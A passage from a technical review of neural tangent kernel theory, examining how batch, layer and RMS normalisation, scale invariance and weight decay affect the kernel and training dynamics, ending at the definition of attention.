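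Separating their effects would take experiments that switch one ingredient on or off, keep everything else fixed and measure the distance from the kernel, and such ablations are scarce. Fort and colleagues came close when they repeated their ResNet-20 runs without batch normalisation and again found an early phase in which linearised training did worse. But they also switched from gradient descent with momentum to Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter, and dropped weight decay. The early departure therefore does not need batch normalisation, but because of these other changes, the runs cannot establish whether batch normalisation makes it larger or smaller.

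The closest evidence on the effect of the loss is a side comparison in the 2020 study by Lee and colleagues, who trained their networks with both cross-entropy and squared loss. Cross-entropy gave a small but consistent gain in accuracy. They did not measure how far the kernel moved under each loss, so the gain could come from a kernel that changes more or from a loss that suits classification better. They left normalisation and attention to future work.

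## Batch normalisation and the kernel at initialisation

Ioffe and Szegedy introduced batch normalisation in 2015, and it soon became a standard part of image classifiers. It acts on one unit of the network at a time. Let h₁, …, h_B be the values of that unit on the B examples of a batch. Batch normalisation replaces each of them by

ĥᵢ = a (hᵢ − μ)/s + c, with μ = (1/B) Σⱼ hⱼ and s² = (1/B) Σⱼ (hⱼ − μ)² + ε.

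Each unit has its own trainable scale a and shift c, which start at 1 and 0. The constant ε, typically around 10⁻⁵, prevents division by zero. Most networks normalise just before the activation.

### A kernel on batches

Since μ and s are computed over the batch, ĥᵢ depends on every example in it. Suppose a unit has the value 2 on some image. If the other three images in the batch give 0, 2 and 0, the mean and the standard deviation are both 1, and the normalised value is 1. If they give 4, 2 and 4, the mean is 3, the standard deviation is still 1, and the normalised value is −1. A ReLU maps the first value to 1 and the second to 0. The same image, with the same weights, can therefore have different outputs and parameter gradients in different batches.

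This breaks the third assumption of the kernel description, that the network treats each input separately. Write fᵢ(X; θ) for the output on example i of batch X, and gᵢ for the derivative of the loss with respect to it. By the same chain-rule argument as before, gradient flow on batch X changes the output on example j of a batch X′ at the rate

dfⱼ(X′)/dt = −Σᵢ [∇fⱼ(X′; θ) · ∇fᵢ(X; θ)] gᵢ.

The equation is still exact, but the kernel in square brackets now depends on the examples' batches as well as the examples themselves. If the whole training set forms a single batch, there is only one X, and the N by N Gram matrix is still well defined. With small random batches, an image's parameter gradient changes with the other images in its batch, so no single N by N matrix describes training.

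A trained network has to classify single images, so common software switches it to evaluation mode, which replaces μ and s with fixed numbers, usually running averages collected during training. The output then depends on only one input, but the network is now a different function of the same parameters, with its own gradients. Training moves the parameters along the training-mode gradients, and the prediction on a new image responds to that movement through the evaluation-mode gradient. The change in the prediction during training therefore depends on the inner product of one gradient of each kind, plus the effect of the changing running averages.

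### The limit at infinite width

The tangent kernel of such a network nevertheless has a deterministic limit at initialisation. Yang (2020) proved this in *Tensor Programs II* for any network composed of matrix multiplications and non-linear functions, which covers convolutions, recurrent layers, attention and batch normalisation. Yang treats batch normalisation and the activation together as one function φ that takes the B values of a unit across the batch and returns B new values. Different units still interact only through the weight matrices, so averages over the m units of a layer converge as the width m grows. The theorem keeps the batch size B fixed in this limit. It also requires ε > 0, because with ε = 0 the derivative of φ has a singularity where all B values are equal.

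For two examples of the same batch, the calculation follows the batch as a whole. In a wide random network, the values of a unit on the B examples are jointly Gaussian with some B by B covariance matrix. Averaging the products φᵢφⱼ over this Gaussian gives the matrix for the next layer, and so on up to the output. On the way back, the derivative of the normalisation multiplies a gradient by

(1/s) (I − 11ᵀ/B) (I − zzᵀ/B),

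where 1 is the vector of ones and z is the vector of normalised values before scale and shift. This matrix mixes the examples, so the output on example i has a non-zero gradient with respect to the hidden values of the whole batch. All of those hidden values come from the same weights. The contribution of a weight matrix to the kernel between outputs i and j is therefore a double sum,

Σₛ Σₜ D(i, s; j, t) C(s, t).

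Here C(s, t) is the average product of the layer's inputs on examples s and t. D(i, s; j, t) is the inner product of the gradient of output i with respect to the layer's values on s and the gradient of output j with respect to the layer's values on t. Without batch normalisation, every term is zero except the one with s = i and t = j.

If i and j belong to different batches, s runs over the first batch and t over the second. The Gaussian then has 2B dimensions, and φ acts on each half separately. Yang, Pennington and colleagues had already set up this 2B by 2B covariance matrix in *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization* (2019). Its diagonal blocks give the covariances within each batch, and its off-diagonal blocks give those between the two batches. The limiting kernel value for two images therefore depends on whether they share a batch and on which other images are in their batches.

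Yang computed the kernel's limit for a fully connected ReLU network with batch normalisation and confirmed it with simulated networks of widths from 64 to 8,192. Batch normalisation therefore satisfies the first assumption, that a deterministic limit exists. The theorem covers only initialisation and does not establish whether the kernel stays at that limit during training.

### The constant mode

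A limiting kernel is useful only if its spectrum is reasonable. Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2019), in *Order and Chaos*, studied how the spectrum of a fully connected network changes with the number of layers L, after the width has gone to infinity. They scale the inputs and the activation σ so that every unit has variance 1 at every depth, and they multiply the biases by β and the weights by √(1 − β²). The outcome depends on

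r = (1 − β²) E[σ′(Z)²],

where Z is a standard Gaussian variable. If r < 1, the kernel, rescaled so that its diagonal is 1, approaches 1 for every pair of inputs as depth grows. They call this order. If r > 1, it approaches 0 for every pair of inputs that are neither equal nor opposite, which they call chaos. An ordered network behaves like the earlier two-point example, with one fast common mode and very slow differences. A chaotic one fits its training data fast, but what it learns about one example hardly affects the others, so it generalises poorly.

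For the ReLU, scaled by √2 to meet their condition, r equals 1 − β², so the network is ordered whenever it has biases. This happens because a ReLU never outputs a negative number, which makes any two inputs look more alike after each layer. By their formula, two perpendicular inputs to a network without biases have a correlation of 0.32 after the first hidden layer, 0.49 after the second and 0.60 after the third. Convergence to a constant kernel can still be slow. The bound on the remaining distance shrinks as r^(L/2), which is still 0.61 at 100 layers with β = 0.1, the value in their experiments.

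The Rayleigh quotient (1/N) 1ᵀK1, where 1 is the all-ones vector, measures the constant part of an N by N Gram matrix K. If all entries of K are close to some number c, the quotient is about cN, so the gap between the constant mode's eigenvalue and the others grows with every example added.

A single batch normalisation after the last activation makes the activations average to zero over the batch, so the average output is β times the last bias, whatever the other parameters are. The average of the N parameter gradients therefore has length β, and the mean entry of K, which is the squared length of that average, is β². The lemma in the paper gives β² for the Rayleigh quotient, but its proof establishes β² for the mean entry, and the quotient is N times larger. The constant mode therefore still grows with N, but with coefficient β² instead of c.

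We can extend the two-point example to four examples whose Gram matrix has 5.05 on the diagonal and 4.95 everywhere else. The constant vector has eigenvalue 19.9, and the other three eigenvalues are 0.1. With the best constant step size, 2/(19.9 + 0.1) = 0.1, reducing every mode to 1% of its initial size again takes 459 steps. Suppose we then subtract the batch mean from the last hidden activations and keep a bias with β = 0.1, leaving out the division by s for simplicity. The diagonal entries become 0.085 and the others −0.015. The mean entry is 0.01, as expected, so the constant vector has eigenvalue 4 × 0.01 = 0.04. The other three eigenvalues are still 0.1. The best step size is now 14.3, and the same reduction takes six steps.

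In this example, without the bias (β = 0), the eigenvalue of the constant vector would be zero and the network could never fit targets with a nonzero average.

The result also assumes that the last normalisation has no trainable shift and takes its statistics from the whole training set. A trainable shift for each unit adds a gradient that, in this parameterisation, raises the mean entry from β² to 1 at initialisation. In the example, the constant mode would then have eigenvalue 4, well below 19.9 but again far above the other eigenvalues.

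Layer normalisation, the usual choice in transformers, subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation over the units of a layer, separately for each input. It leaves the third assumption intact. Jacot and colleagues prove that, at infinite width, layer normalisation has no effect if applied before the activation, because the mean and variance over a very wide layer are already 0 and 1. Applying it after the activation is equivalent to replacing σ by a version with mean 0 and variance 1 under Gaussian input. Any such non-linear activation has E[σ′(Z)²] > 1, so the network becomes chaotic for small β. For the normalised ReLU, this expectation is π/(π − 1), or about 1.47.

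### Which layer to normalise

Karakida, Akaho and Amari (2019), in *The Normalization Method for Alleviating Pathological Sharpness in Wide Neural Networks*, also found the constant mode, but by analysing the Fisher information matrix. For squared loss and a single output, this matrix is the average of ∇f ∇fᵀ over the training examples, with one row and one column per parameter. When the network fits its training data perfectly, the matrix equals the Hessian of the loss, so its largest eigenvalue measures how sharply the loss curves at that point.

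The Fisher matrix and the Gram matrix of the tangent kernel have the same non-zero eigenvalues, up to a factor of N. Let R be the matrix whose columns are the N parameter gradients, each divided by √N. The Fisher matrix is RRᵀ, and the Gram matrix divided by N is RᵀR. If v is an eigenvector of RᵀR with a non-zero eigenvalue λ, then Rv is an eigenvector of RRᵀ with the same eigenvalue. R maps the constant vector to a multiple of the average parameter gradient.

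Karakida and colleagues work in the standard parameterisation, with independent Gaussian inputs. All pairs of examples then look alike, so RᵀR has entries of about um/N on the diagonal and vm/N elsewhere, where m is the width and u and v are constants that depend on the architecture. If the network has biases, or an activation with a non-zero mean such as the ReLU, v is positive. The constant mode has eigenvalue m(v + (u − v)/N), which grows in proportion to the width, and they call this pathological sharpness. The remaining eigenvalues are about m(u − v)/N.

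Subtracting the mean of the output over the training set removes only the constant mode. Whether this lowers the order of the largest eigenvalue depends on N, because m(u − v)/N still grows with the width if N is fixed but stays bounded if N is proportional to m. In that case, small random deviations between the entries can still add up, and under a standard independence assumption about the gradients, the largest eigenvalue provably lies between order 1 and order √m. In simulations with N = m, it did not grow with the width. Dividing the output by its standard deviation changes only constants.

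In a training experiment with 1,000 examples, unnormalised ReLU networks diverged at learning rates above 2/λ_max, a limit that falls as the width grows. With mean subtraction in the last layer, the networks could train at higher rates, and the highest usable rate no longer depended on the width.

Normalising every layer except the last does not stop the largest eigenvalue from growing in proportion to m. If the activation is non-negative, the last hidden layer still produces activations with a positive mean, and these are the gradients of the output with respect to the last layer's weights. For a ReLU after batch normalisation and a large dataset, the average squared activation is 1/2 and the average product on two different examples is 1/(2π), or about 0.16. This positive average product is enough to cause the growth. Ordinary image classifiers normalise before each ReLU but not at the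 output, so few of them get the improvement in the spectrum that comes from normalising the last layer.

Karakida and colleagues also find that layer normalisation leaves the largest eigenvalue at order m, which seems to conflict with the chaotic effect in *Order and Chaos*. The results differ because of where the normalisation is placed. Karakida and colleagues normalise before the activation, where layer normalisation has no effect on a wide hidden layer, and on the output layer they subtract a mean over outputs instead of over examples. The chaotic effect needs normalisation after the activation, where it removes the positive mean of the ReLU.

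### Gradients that grow with depth

Controlling the constant mode does not guarantee a well-behaved kernel, because batch normalisation also affects the size of the gradients. Yang and colleagues analysed fully connected networks with batch normalisation before every activation, at infinite width and initialisation. For common activations, the covariance matrix of a batch approaches a form in which all examples have the same norm and every pair has the same correlation as depth grows. They proved that whenever this happens, the squared gradient norm grows exponentially from the output back to the input.

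For a ReLU and a large batch, the gradient's growth factor follows from the variances. Normalised values have variance 1, and after the ReLU their mean square is 1/2. Of this, 1/(2π) is common to all examples in the batch. The next normalisation subtracts the common part, leaving 1/2 − 1/(2π) = 0.341, and rescales the remainder to variance 1. In the backward pass, this rescaling multiplies the squared gradient by 1/0.341, and the ReLU, which blocks half of the values, multiplies it by 1/2. The squared gradient therefore grows by a factor of π/(π − 1), or about 1.467, per layer. Over 50 layers, the gradient norm grows by a factor of about 14,000.

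The exact formula gives higher factors for small batches: 3.08 for four examples, 1.79 for eight and 1.49 for 64. A network without any activation function has the lowest factor, (B − 2)/(B − 3) for batch size B, which is still above 1. Changing the variance of the initial weights, the usual remedy for exploding gradients, has no effect because the normalisation cancels it. At initialisation, the theorem contradicts the conjecture in the original batch normalisation paper that the method might keep the singular values of each layer's Jacobian near 1.

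The trace of the Gram matrix is a sum of squared gradients over all layers, so this growth makes the layers nearest the input dominate it. With a growth factor of 1.467 per layer, the first five layers of a very deep network account for about 85% of the trace. The stable step size for the linearised network shrinks exponentially with depth as the kernel grows.

Depth also reduces the correlation between batches. Yang and colleagues passed two batches of 64 points, differing in a single point, through a linear network with batch normalisation. The batches were almost perfectly correlated at the input but quickly decorrelated from layer to layer. The theory predicts exponential decay for any activation that leads to this kind of limit, and the correlation between the gradients of two batches decays at the same rate. In a deep network, the kernel between examples in different batches should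 therefore be small compared with the kernel within a batch, so a step on one batch would have little systematic effect on the outputs for the next.

To test whether the explosion limits training, they trained ReLU networks of width 384 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with many depths and batch sizes. Networks deeper than about 50 layers did not train at any batch size. The maximum trainable depth closely followed the theory, at around 16/ln(λ) layers, where λ is the growth factor. For large batches, this is about 42 layers. The multiplier 16 is an empirical fit and does not come from the theorem. Replacing plain gradient descent with RMSProp, an optimiser that rescales the step for each parameter, hardly changed the maximum depth. Making the activations closer to linear at initialisation allowed much deeper networks to train, as did raising ε to around 1.

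Networks with 10 to 50 layers start with very unequal gradients across layers, so it is surprising that they train at all. Yang and colleagues recorded the first ten training steps and found that the imbalance largely disappears after the first. The huge gradients near the input make the weights there very large, and the gradient through a normalised layer shrinks in proportion to the size of its input. In networks up to a certain depth, gradients therefore have similar sizes across layers from the second step on. In deeper networks, the gradients near the input become so small that the layers there stay almost constant.

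This relaxation allows the network to train, but the kernel model still fails. If one step changes the relative gradients of the layers by orders of magnitude, the kernel at initialisation no longer describes the network by the second step. The result depends on a finite learning rate, since infinitely small steps would change the weights gradually, but a rate small enough to avoid the jump would have to shrink exponentially with depth.

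### Networks without the explosion

The explosion theorem covers plain stacks of layers, but most deep networks with batch normalisation have shortcut connections. A shortcut gives the gradient a path around the normalised layers, so the growth factors need not multiply. Yang and colleagues cite two studies with more favourable results for residual networks. Balduzzi and colleagues (2017) found that batch normalisation helps gradients travel through deep residual networks, and Bjorck and colleagues (2018) concluded that it improves the gradient dynamics there and so permits much larger learning rates. The factor of 1.467 per layer therefore can't be used to predict gradient growth in residual networks like the ResNet-20 of the kernel-distance measurements.

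Meterez, Immer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Training Without Depth Limits*, showed that even a plain stack can avoid exploding gradients. Their network has no activation functions, its batch normalisation divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean, and the batch size equals the width m. The decisive change is that the initial weights are random orthogonal matrices instead of matrices with independent Gaussian entries. Multiplying a gradient by an orthogonal matrix leaves its length unchanged, so only the normalisation can make the gradient grow.

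They bound that growth using the isometry gap, which is zero when the representations of the batch are perpendicular and equally long, and infinite when they are linearly dependent. The logarithm of the growth in one layer is at most of the order of the gap. The gap shrinks exponentially with depth, so the sum of these logarithms over all layers stays bounded at any depth. The expected logarithm of the gradient norm is then at most a constant times m⁵(φ₀³ + 1), where m is the width and φ₀ is the gap of the input batch.

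This bound matters because it does not depend on depth. Its numerical value is useless, since m⁵ is already ten billion at width 100. The bound also grows with the width, so it gives no information about the infinite-width limit in which the limiting NTK exists. It does not contradict the explosion theorem, which assumes Gaussian weights and a fixed batch size while the width goes to infinity.

The proof needs linearly independent inputs, and a batch with repeated images produced exploding gradients in the experiments of Meterez and colleagues. Restoring the mean subtraction made no difference there. Non-linear activations do matter, because they keep the isometry gap from reaching zero. For tanh and sine, Meterez and colleagues multiply the input of each activation by a gain that decreases from layer to layer, which makes the deeper layers more nearly linear. With this change and orthogonal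 weights, networks of width 100 trained on CIFAR-10 at almost the same speed whatever their depth, and they reached much higher training accuracy than the linear network. The evidence for these activations is experimental, and the method relies on the activations being nearly linear around zero, which ReLU is not.

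## Scale invariance and the moving kernel in normalised networks

Batch normalisation rescales every unit, so the length of a unit's incoming weight vector affects the gradients, and therefore the tangent kernel, but not the network's output. Training changes this length, which moves the kernel through a mechanism that unnormalised networks lack.

### The kernel and the weight norm

Let w be the incoming weight vector of one normalised unit. Multiplying w by a constant c > 0 multiplies the unit's value on every example by c. The mean and the standard deviation over the batch grow by the same factor, so the normalised values stay the same and

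f(cw) = f(w) for every c > 0.

This property, scale invariance, is only approximate when the small constant ε in the denominator is fixed. *Theoretical Analysis of Auto Rate-Tuning by Batch Normalization* (Arora, Li and Lyu, 2018) makes it exact by letting ε grow with the squared length of w.

Differentiating both sides with respect to c at c = 1 gives ∇f(w) · w = 0, so the gradient is perpendicular to w. Differentiating with respect to w gives c ∇f(cw) = ∇f(w), so the gradient at cw is 1/c times the gradient at w. The empirical NTK is a sum of contributions from separate blocks of parameters, and the contribution of w is

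K_w(x, x′) = ∇_w f(x) · ∇_w f(x′) = k(x, x′) / ‖w‖²,

where k depends on the direction of w and on the other parameters, but not on the length of w. Doubling the length quarters the contribution. Because a small gradient step scales the kernel by the learning rate η, quartering K_w has the same effect as quartering the learning rate for w. The ratio η/‖w‖² is called the effective learning rate.

If all trainable parameters were scale-invariant and all weight vectors grew by the same factor, the kernel would change only in scale. The kernel distance would then stay at zero, even though learning would slow down. If some layers grow faster than others, the layers' relative contributions to the kernel change, and so does the kernel's shape.

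Under exact gradient flow, w can change direction but its length stays constant. Its squared norm changes at the rate 2 w · dw/dt = −2 w · ∇L, where L is the loss, and this is zero because the gradient is perpendicular to w. In ordinary training, a gradient step has finite size and is perpendicular to w, so it lengthens w, while weight decay shortens it. The kernel description excludes finite steps by assuming small learning rates, and its output equation has no term for weight decay.

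### A few steps by hand

Let u be the length of the loss gradient at the unit vector w/‖w‖, so that the gradient at w has length u/‖w‖. By Pythagoras' theorem, one step gives

‖w_next‖² = (1 − ηλ)² ‖w‖² + η²u²/‖w‖²,

where λ now stands for the weight decay coefficient and not for an eigenvalue. The table follows the squared norm for η = 0.5, keeping u = 2 throughout for simplicity. The weight decay of 0.2 is far stronger than in practice, so that its effect shows within a few steps.

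| Step | No weight decay | λ = 0.2, start at 1 | λ = 0.2, start at 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 9.00 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.81 | 7.40 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 2.02 | 6.13 |
| 3 | 2.90 | 2.13 | 5.13 |
| 4 | 3.24 | 2.20 | 4.35 |
| Limit | none | 2.29 | 2.29 |

Without weight decay, the contribution of w to the kernel falls to 31% of its initial value in four steps and to about 7% in a hundred. With a learning rate ten times lower and ten times as many steps, the squared norm reaches only 1.34 instead of 3.24, so the growth comes from the step size. With weight decay, the kernel contributions in the two runs differ by a factor of nine at the start and a factor of two after four steps, and they are equal by the end.

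### Automatic rate tuning

The earlier two-point example diverged at a learning rate of 0.25 because the stability limit was 0.2, which is 2 divided by the kernel's largest eigenvalue of 10. If that kernel had come entirely from scale-invariant weights, the overshooting steps would have increased the norm of the weights. Once the squared norm had grown by a little over 25%, the largest eigenvalue would have fallen below 8, and the rate of 0.25 would have been stable.

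Arora, Li and Lyu split the parameters into scale-invariant ones and the rest, and assume a suitably small learning rate for the rest. They prove that full-batch gradient descent then approaches a stationary point at the rate T^(−1/2) in T steps, whatever fixed learning rate the scale-invariant weights have. This matches the best rate for a well-tuned step size. The proof uses the fact that the effective learning rate can't stay too high. Either the weights stop growing, or they grow until every step lowers the loss, after which the total decrease in the loss limits their further growth. With random batches, the rate is T^(−1/4) up to logarithmic factors.

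The theorem requires smooth activations, which excludes ReLU, and covers only training without weight decay. Convergence to a stationary point also doesn't guarantee zero loss. Still, a normalised network can converge at learning rates where its linearisation, the kernel model, would diverge, because the network's kernel shrinks.

### Weight decay as a rising learning rate

Weight decay cannot penalise complicated functions when the weights are scale-invariant, because shrinking the weights leaves the function unchanged. *Norm matters* (2018) reports that VGG11, a convolutional network, reached similar accuracy on CIFAR-10 without weight decay as with it, once the learning rate compensated for the difference in norms.

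*An Exponential Learning Rate Schedule for Deep Learning* (Li and Arora, 2019) proves that training a normalised network with a constant learning rate and weight decay passes through exactly the same sequence of functions as training with an exponentially growing rate and no weight decay. Multiplying the weights by c and the learning rate by c² leaves the current function and all later functions in the run unchanged. Weight decay λ at learning rate η shrinks the weights by the factor 1 − ηλ in each step, which therefore has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by (1 − ηλ)^(−2). With a learning rate of 0.1, weight decay of 0.0005 and momentum of 0.9, the equivalent rate grows by 48% per epoch on CIFAR-10, or by a factor of about 40 trillion over 80 epochs.

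The two runs compute the same function at every step, but their kernels differ by very large factors. Only the product of the learning rate and the kernel affects the course of training.

### The equilibrium

In the norm equation, growth and decay balance when ‖w‖² is about u√(η/(2λ)). The effective learning rate is then √(2ηλ)/u, and w turns by an angle of about √(2ηλ) per step. *Spherical Motion Dynamics* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proves that the norm converges to this equilibrium if the average of u² stays roughly constant over a stretch of training. The distance from equilibrium shrinks by a factor of about 1 − 4ηλ per step for plain stochastic gradient descent, and up to ten times faster with momentum of 0.9. The paper's measurements on ImageNet and MSCOCO, two large image datasets, agreed well with the predicted norms and angles.

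For a learning rate of 0.1 and weight decay of 0.0005, the characteristic time is 5,000 steps without momentum, or 13 epochs of CIFAR-10 at batch size 128. With momentum, it is just over one epoch. A standard run therefore spends much of its time near equilibrium, except in the last phase, when two tenfold cuts in the learning rate have made the characteristic time a hundred times longer.

Li, Lyu and Arora (2020), in *Reconciling Modern Deep Learning with Traditional Optimization Analyses*, call the product ηλ the intrinsic learning rate. They model training with a stochastic differential equation in which gradient noise increases the weight norm, and find that the initial learning rate and norm affect the dynamics only temporarily. The model also explains the familiar pattern in which the error drops after the learning rate is cut and then slowly rises again. A tenfold cut reduces the effective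 rate tenfold at first, but at the new equilibrium the effective rate is only √10 (about 3.2) times lower than before the cut.

They also conjecture that, after a number of steps of order 1/(ηλ), the distribution of the network's outputs no longer depends on where training started. They support this with experiments. On MNIST, they trained a four-layer convolutional network 500 times under each of three schedules that shared the same intrinsic rate from epoch 81. From then on the average errors coincided, and the measured differences between the distributions of predictions shrank as they added runs. On CIFAR-10, they trained a 32-layer residual network under five random schedules for 500 epochs, then switched all five runs to common settings. The runs converged to similar accuracy and norms, and all reached about 95% test accuracy after a final cut.

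The conjecture concerns outputs, not weights. Averaging the weights from two epochs of the same run raised test accuracy by 2%, but averaging across runs with different initial weights does not raise it, so each run still seems to stay in its own region of weight space. Li and colleagues also fixed the last layer and the scales and shifts of batch normalisation, all of which ordinary training adjusts, to make the networks fully scale-invariant.

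*Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics* (Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva et al., 2025) studies the equilibrium of a thin residual network with 43,692 parameters over a million steps. If gradient noise is equally strong in all directions, the theory predicts that the probability density of a weight direction with loss L is proportional to exp(−L/T), where the temperature T grows with the effective learning rate. Training then ends in a distribution over directions rather than at a single one. The measured weight norms were proportional to the fourth root of η/λ, as predicted, except at large η and λ, where finite steps along the average gradient increased the norms further.

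They also interpret the equilibrium as an ideal gas and test this mainly through entropy, a measure of how widely the weights spread. With d parameters, the derivative of entropy in ln η minus its derivative in ln λ should be (d − 1)/2, and the measurements agree to about 3%. However, the predicted difference follows from scale invariance alone. Multiplying η by c² and dividing λ by c² multiplies all weights by c and leaves the distribution of directions unchanged, which raises the entropy by exactly the predicted amount. The test confirms that directions depend on η and λ only through their product, but it is weak evidence for the gas analogy.

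### Is the equilibrium compatible with a fixed kernel?

Two of the five assumptions of the kernel description are not in question here. The kernel at initialisation can be deterministic whatever happens later, and the norm equation holds for any loss, including squared loss. Batch normalisation breaks the assumption that the network treats inputs separately from the start, and the equilibrium does not restore it.

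The assumption of small learning rates conflicts with the equilibrium. Under gradient flow the growth term vanishes, so weight decay would shrink scale-invariant weights towards zero. Li and Arora show that gradient flow with weight decay follows the same path of functions as gradient flow without it, but at an exponentially increasing speed. Training with finite steps can't follow that path for long, and the balance it reaches between growth and decay doesn't exist under gradient flow.

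A constant kernel is also incompatible with the equilibrium, in both scale and shape. The kernel's scale moves to a value that depends on η and λ instead of the initial norm. Its shape can change because the weights keep turning, by about 0.01 radians per step at a learning rate of 0.1 and weight decay of 0.0005. If noise alone moved the weights, their average overlap with a starting direction would decay as exp(−ηλt) after t steps under the stochastic model, falling to 37% in 20,000 steps. The loss gradient alters this figure, but Li and colleagues found that the distance between a network's weights at different epochs was of the same magnitude as the weights themselves, whereas in the kernel regime weights move by a vanishing fraction of their size.

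The conjecture that networks with different initial norms end with the same distribution of outputs raises a more basic difficulty. In kernel regression, the final predictor depends on the initial kernel, which depends on the relative sizes of the layers' initial weights. If the conjecture holds, the initial kernel can't determine the networks' predictions. A linearisation around later weights, such as the one Fort and colleagues found, could still be useful because runs stay in one region for a long time.

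### Training that does not settle

A normalised network with weight decay may never settle at zero training error, even in full-batch training, unlike a kernel model with a positive smallest eigenvalue. When the error is small, the gradients are too small to offset the weight decay, so the weights shrink. The kernel then grows as 1/‖w‖² until its largest eigenvalue exceeds 2/η. If the two-point kernel, with largest eigenvalue 10, came entirely from scale-invariant weights, a learning rate η of 0.1 would be stable at first. With weight decay of 0.0005, the squared norm would halve in about 6,900 steps, after which any remaining error in the fast mode would grow.

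Li and colleagues observed such instability in a residual network trained on 1,000 images in full batches. The network repeatedly reached 100% training accuracy but could not stay there. Li and Arora prove a related result for a linear classifier with logistic loss. With either batch normalisation or weight decay alone, training approaches the best solution, but with both, the error keeps returning to a level of order √(ηλ), no matter how large the batches are.

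Even without weight decay, the kernel can grow too large for the learning rate. Gao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanism Study of Delayed Loss Spikes in Batch-Normalized Linear Models*, analyse linear regression with uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, where the output is the normalised value times a trainable scale a. The gradient in w is proportional to a. Let the best solution have length 1. If the angle between w and the best direction is small, one step multiplies it by about 1 − ηa/‖w‖². With an effective rate η/‖w‖² of 3 and a = 0.1, this factor is 0.7 and the angle shrinks. As a approaches its target of 1, the factor approaches −2, so each step nearly doubles the size of the angle. The loss can therefore look settled and then spike. The growing steps are perpendicular to w, so they lengthen it, which lowers the effective rate and ends the spike.

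Gao and colleagues prove that no such rise occurs in this example if η/‖w‖² is below 2. Their sufficient condition for a delayed rise seems impossible to satisfy as printed, because it requires a to be both below a sixth of its current target and within half a percent of that target. The small-angle calculation does not depend on that condition. Gao and colleagues present their work as a study of one mechanism and do not establish that it causes spikes in large models.

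### What very large width would change

In the NTK parameterisation, a hidden weight matrix has m² entries of variance 1, where m is the width, so its squared norm is about m². The squared norm of the loss gradient is of order one. A single gradient step therefore raises the squared norm of the weights by a fraction of order η²/m², so the growth over any fixed number of steps vanishes as the width goes to infinity. Weight decay, by contrast, removes the same fraction of the norm per step at every width.

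Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari (2020), in *On the training dynamics of deep networks with L2 regularization*, derive the effect of weight decay on an infinitely wide network under gradient flow. If multiplying all parameters by c multiplies the output by c^k, the kernel obeys

dK/dt = −2(k − 1) λ K.

The result rests on a conjecture about wide networks that is proved for polynomial activations and supported by experiments for common ones. For a ReLU network without biases, k is the number of layers. With more than one layer, the kernel decays, and with squared loss the output decays too. *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks* (2022) gives the same end point of zero for the NTK parameterisation, but a non-trivial end point for the feature-learning limit.

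A fully scale-invariant network has k = 0, so its kernel grows as exp(2λt) with its shape unchanged. This model is still solvable, and for squared loss a mode with initial eigenvalue q decays as exp(−q(exp(2λt) − 1)/(2λ)). With finite steps, however, the growth ends in the same instability as before, after a time that does not depend on the width. Adding a trainable output layer without normalisation gives k = 1, and by the formula the kernel then stays constant in that limit despite weight decay. This happens because the output weights shrink along with the hidden ones, and the two effects on the hidden gradients cancel.

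Weight normalisation, which divides each weight vector by its own length and involves no batch, allows an explicit bound at finite width. Cisneros-Velarde, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Optimization and Generalization Guarantees for Weight Normalization*, consider smooth activations that are zero at zero. They bound the Hessian of the network's output by a constant times

L³ / (√m · min(‖w‖, ‖w‖²)),

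where L is the depth and ‖w‖ the length of the shortest hidden weight vector. Both greater width and longer weights therefore reduce the curvature. But longer weights also shrink the gradients. For the scale-invariant weights alone, curvature and squared gradient both fall as 1/‖w‖², so the lazy-training ratio of Chizat and colleagues does not improve. Long weights make the whole network more nearly linear mainly by slowing the hidden layers until the output layer does most of the learning. The convergence guarantee that Cisneros-Velarde and colleagues derive does not use a fixed kernel. It requires the squared loss gradient to stay large enough relative to the loss.

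### Layer and RMS normalisation in transformers

RMS normalisation works like layer normalisation but does not subtract the mean. A weight matrix directly before either of them is scale-invariant as a whole, but its individual rows are not, because all units of the layer share one divisor. The perpendicular gradient and the factor 1/‖w‖² follow from scale invariance alone, so they hold for such a matrix too. The rate-tuning theorem of Arora, Li and Lyu also covers layer normalisation. The equivalence proved by Li and Arora does too, as long as the unnormalised output weights stay fixed during training.

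Most current transformers normalise the input to each attention or feed-forward block. Each block adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream. Doubling the output matrix of one block raises that block's share of the sum, so the matrix is not scale-invariant by itself. Doubling every matrix that writes to the stream, including the input embedding, doubles the whole sum, and the next normalisation cancels the change. These matrices are therefore scale-invariant only as a group, and only their combined norm is constant under gradient flow. The query and key matrices, which determine the attention weights, are scale-invariant only in models that normalise queries and keys.

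Transformers also usually train with AdamW, a version of Adam with separate weight decay. The proofs for plain gradient descent do not cover AdamW, but Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025) describe its equilibrium in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*. AdamW makes the length of an update nearly independent of the size of the gradient, so the norm of the weights settles in proportion to √(η/λ) instead of the fourth root of η/λ. The relative update, which is the length of an update divided by the norm of the weights, is again proportional to √(ηλ).

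Kosson and colleagues measured these quantities while training LLaMA language models of different widths, and their results limit what infinite-width theory can explain here. For Adam, muP lowers the learning rate of hidden layers in proportion to 1/m. This scaling assumes that updates align with a layer's inputs more strongly than the weights do, by a factor that grows as √m. The assumption held only briefly at the start of training, and then the factor fell to about one at every width they compared. After that, wide and narrow models needed equal relative updates for their hidden representations to change at the same relative rate. Weight decay produced equal relative updates if its coefficient λ increased with width to keep ηλ constant. When λ was left unchanged, the wider models changed too slowly, and the best learning rate no longer transferred from narrow to wide models.

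## Attention layers at infinite width

Attention works on inputs with several positions, such as the tokens of a text (words or pieces of words) or the pixels of an image. Let x₁, …, x_T be the vectors of length m that represent the T positions of one input at some layer. An attention head multiplies each xᵢ by three weight matrices, which gives a query qᵢ = W_Q xᵢ, a key kᵢ = W_K xᵢ and a value vᵢ = W_V xᵢ. Queries and keys have length d, the head size. The head then computes

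sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d,  aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(sᵢₗ),  zᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ.

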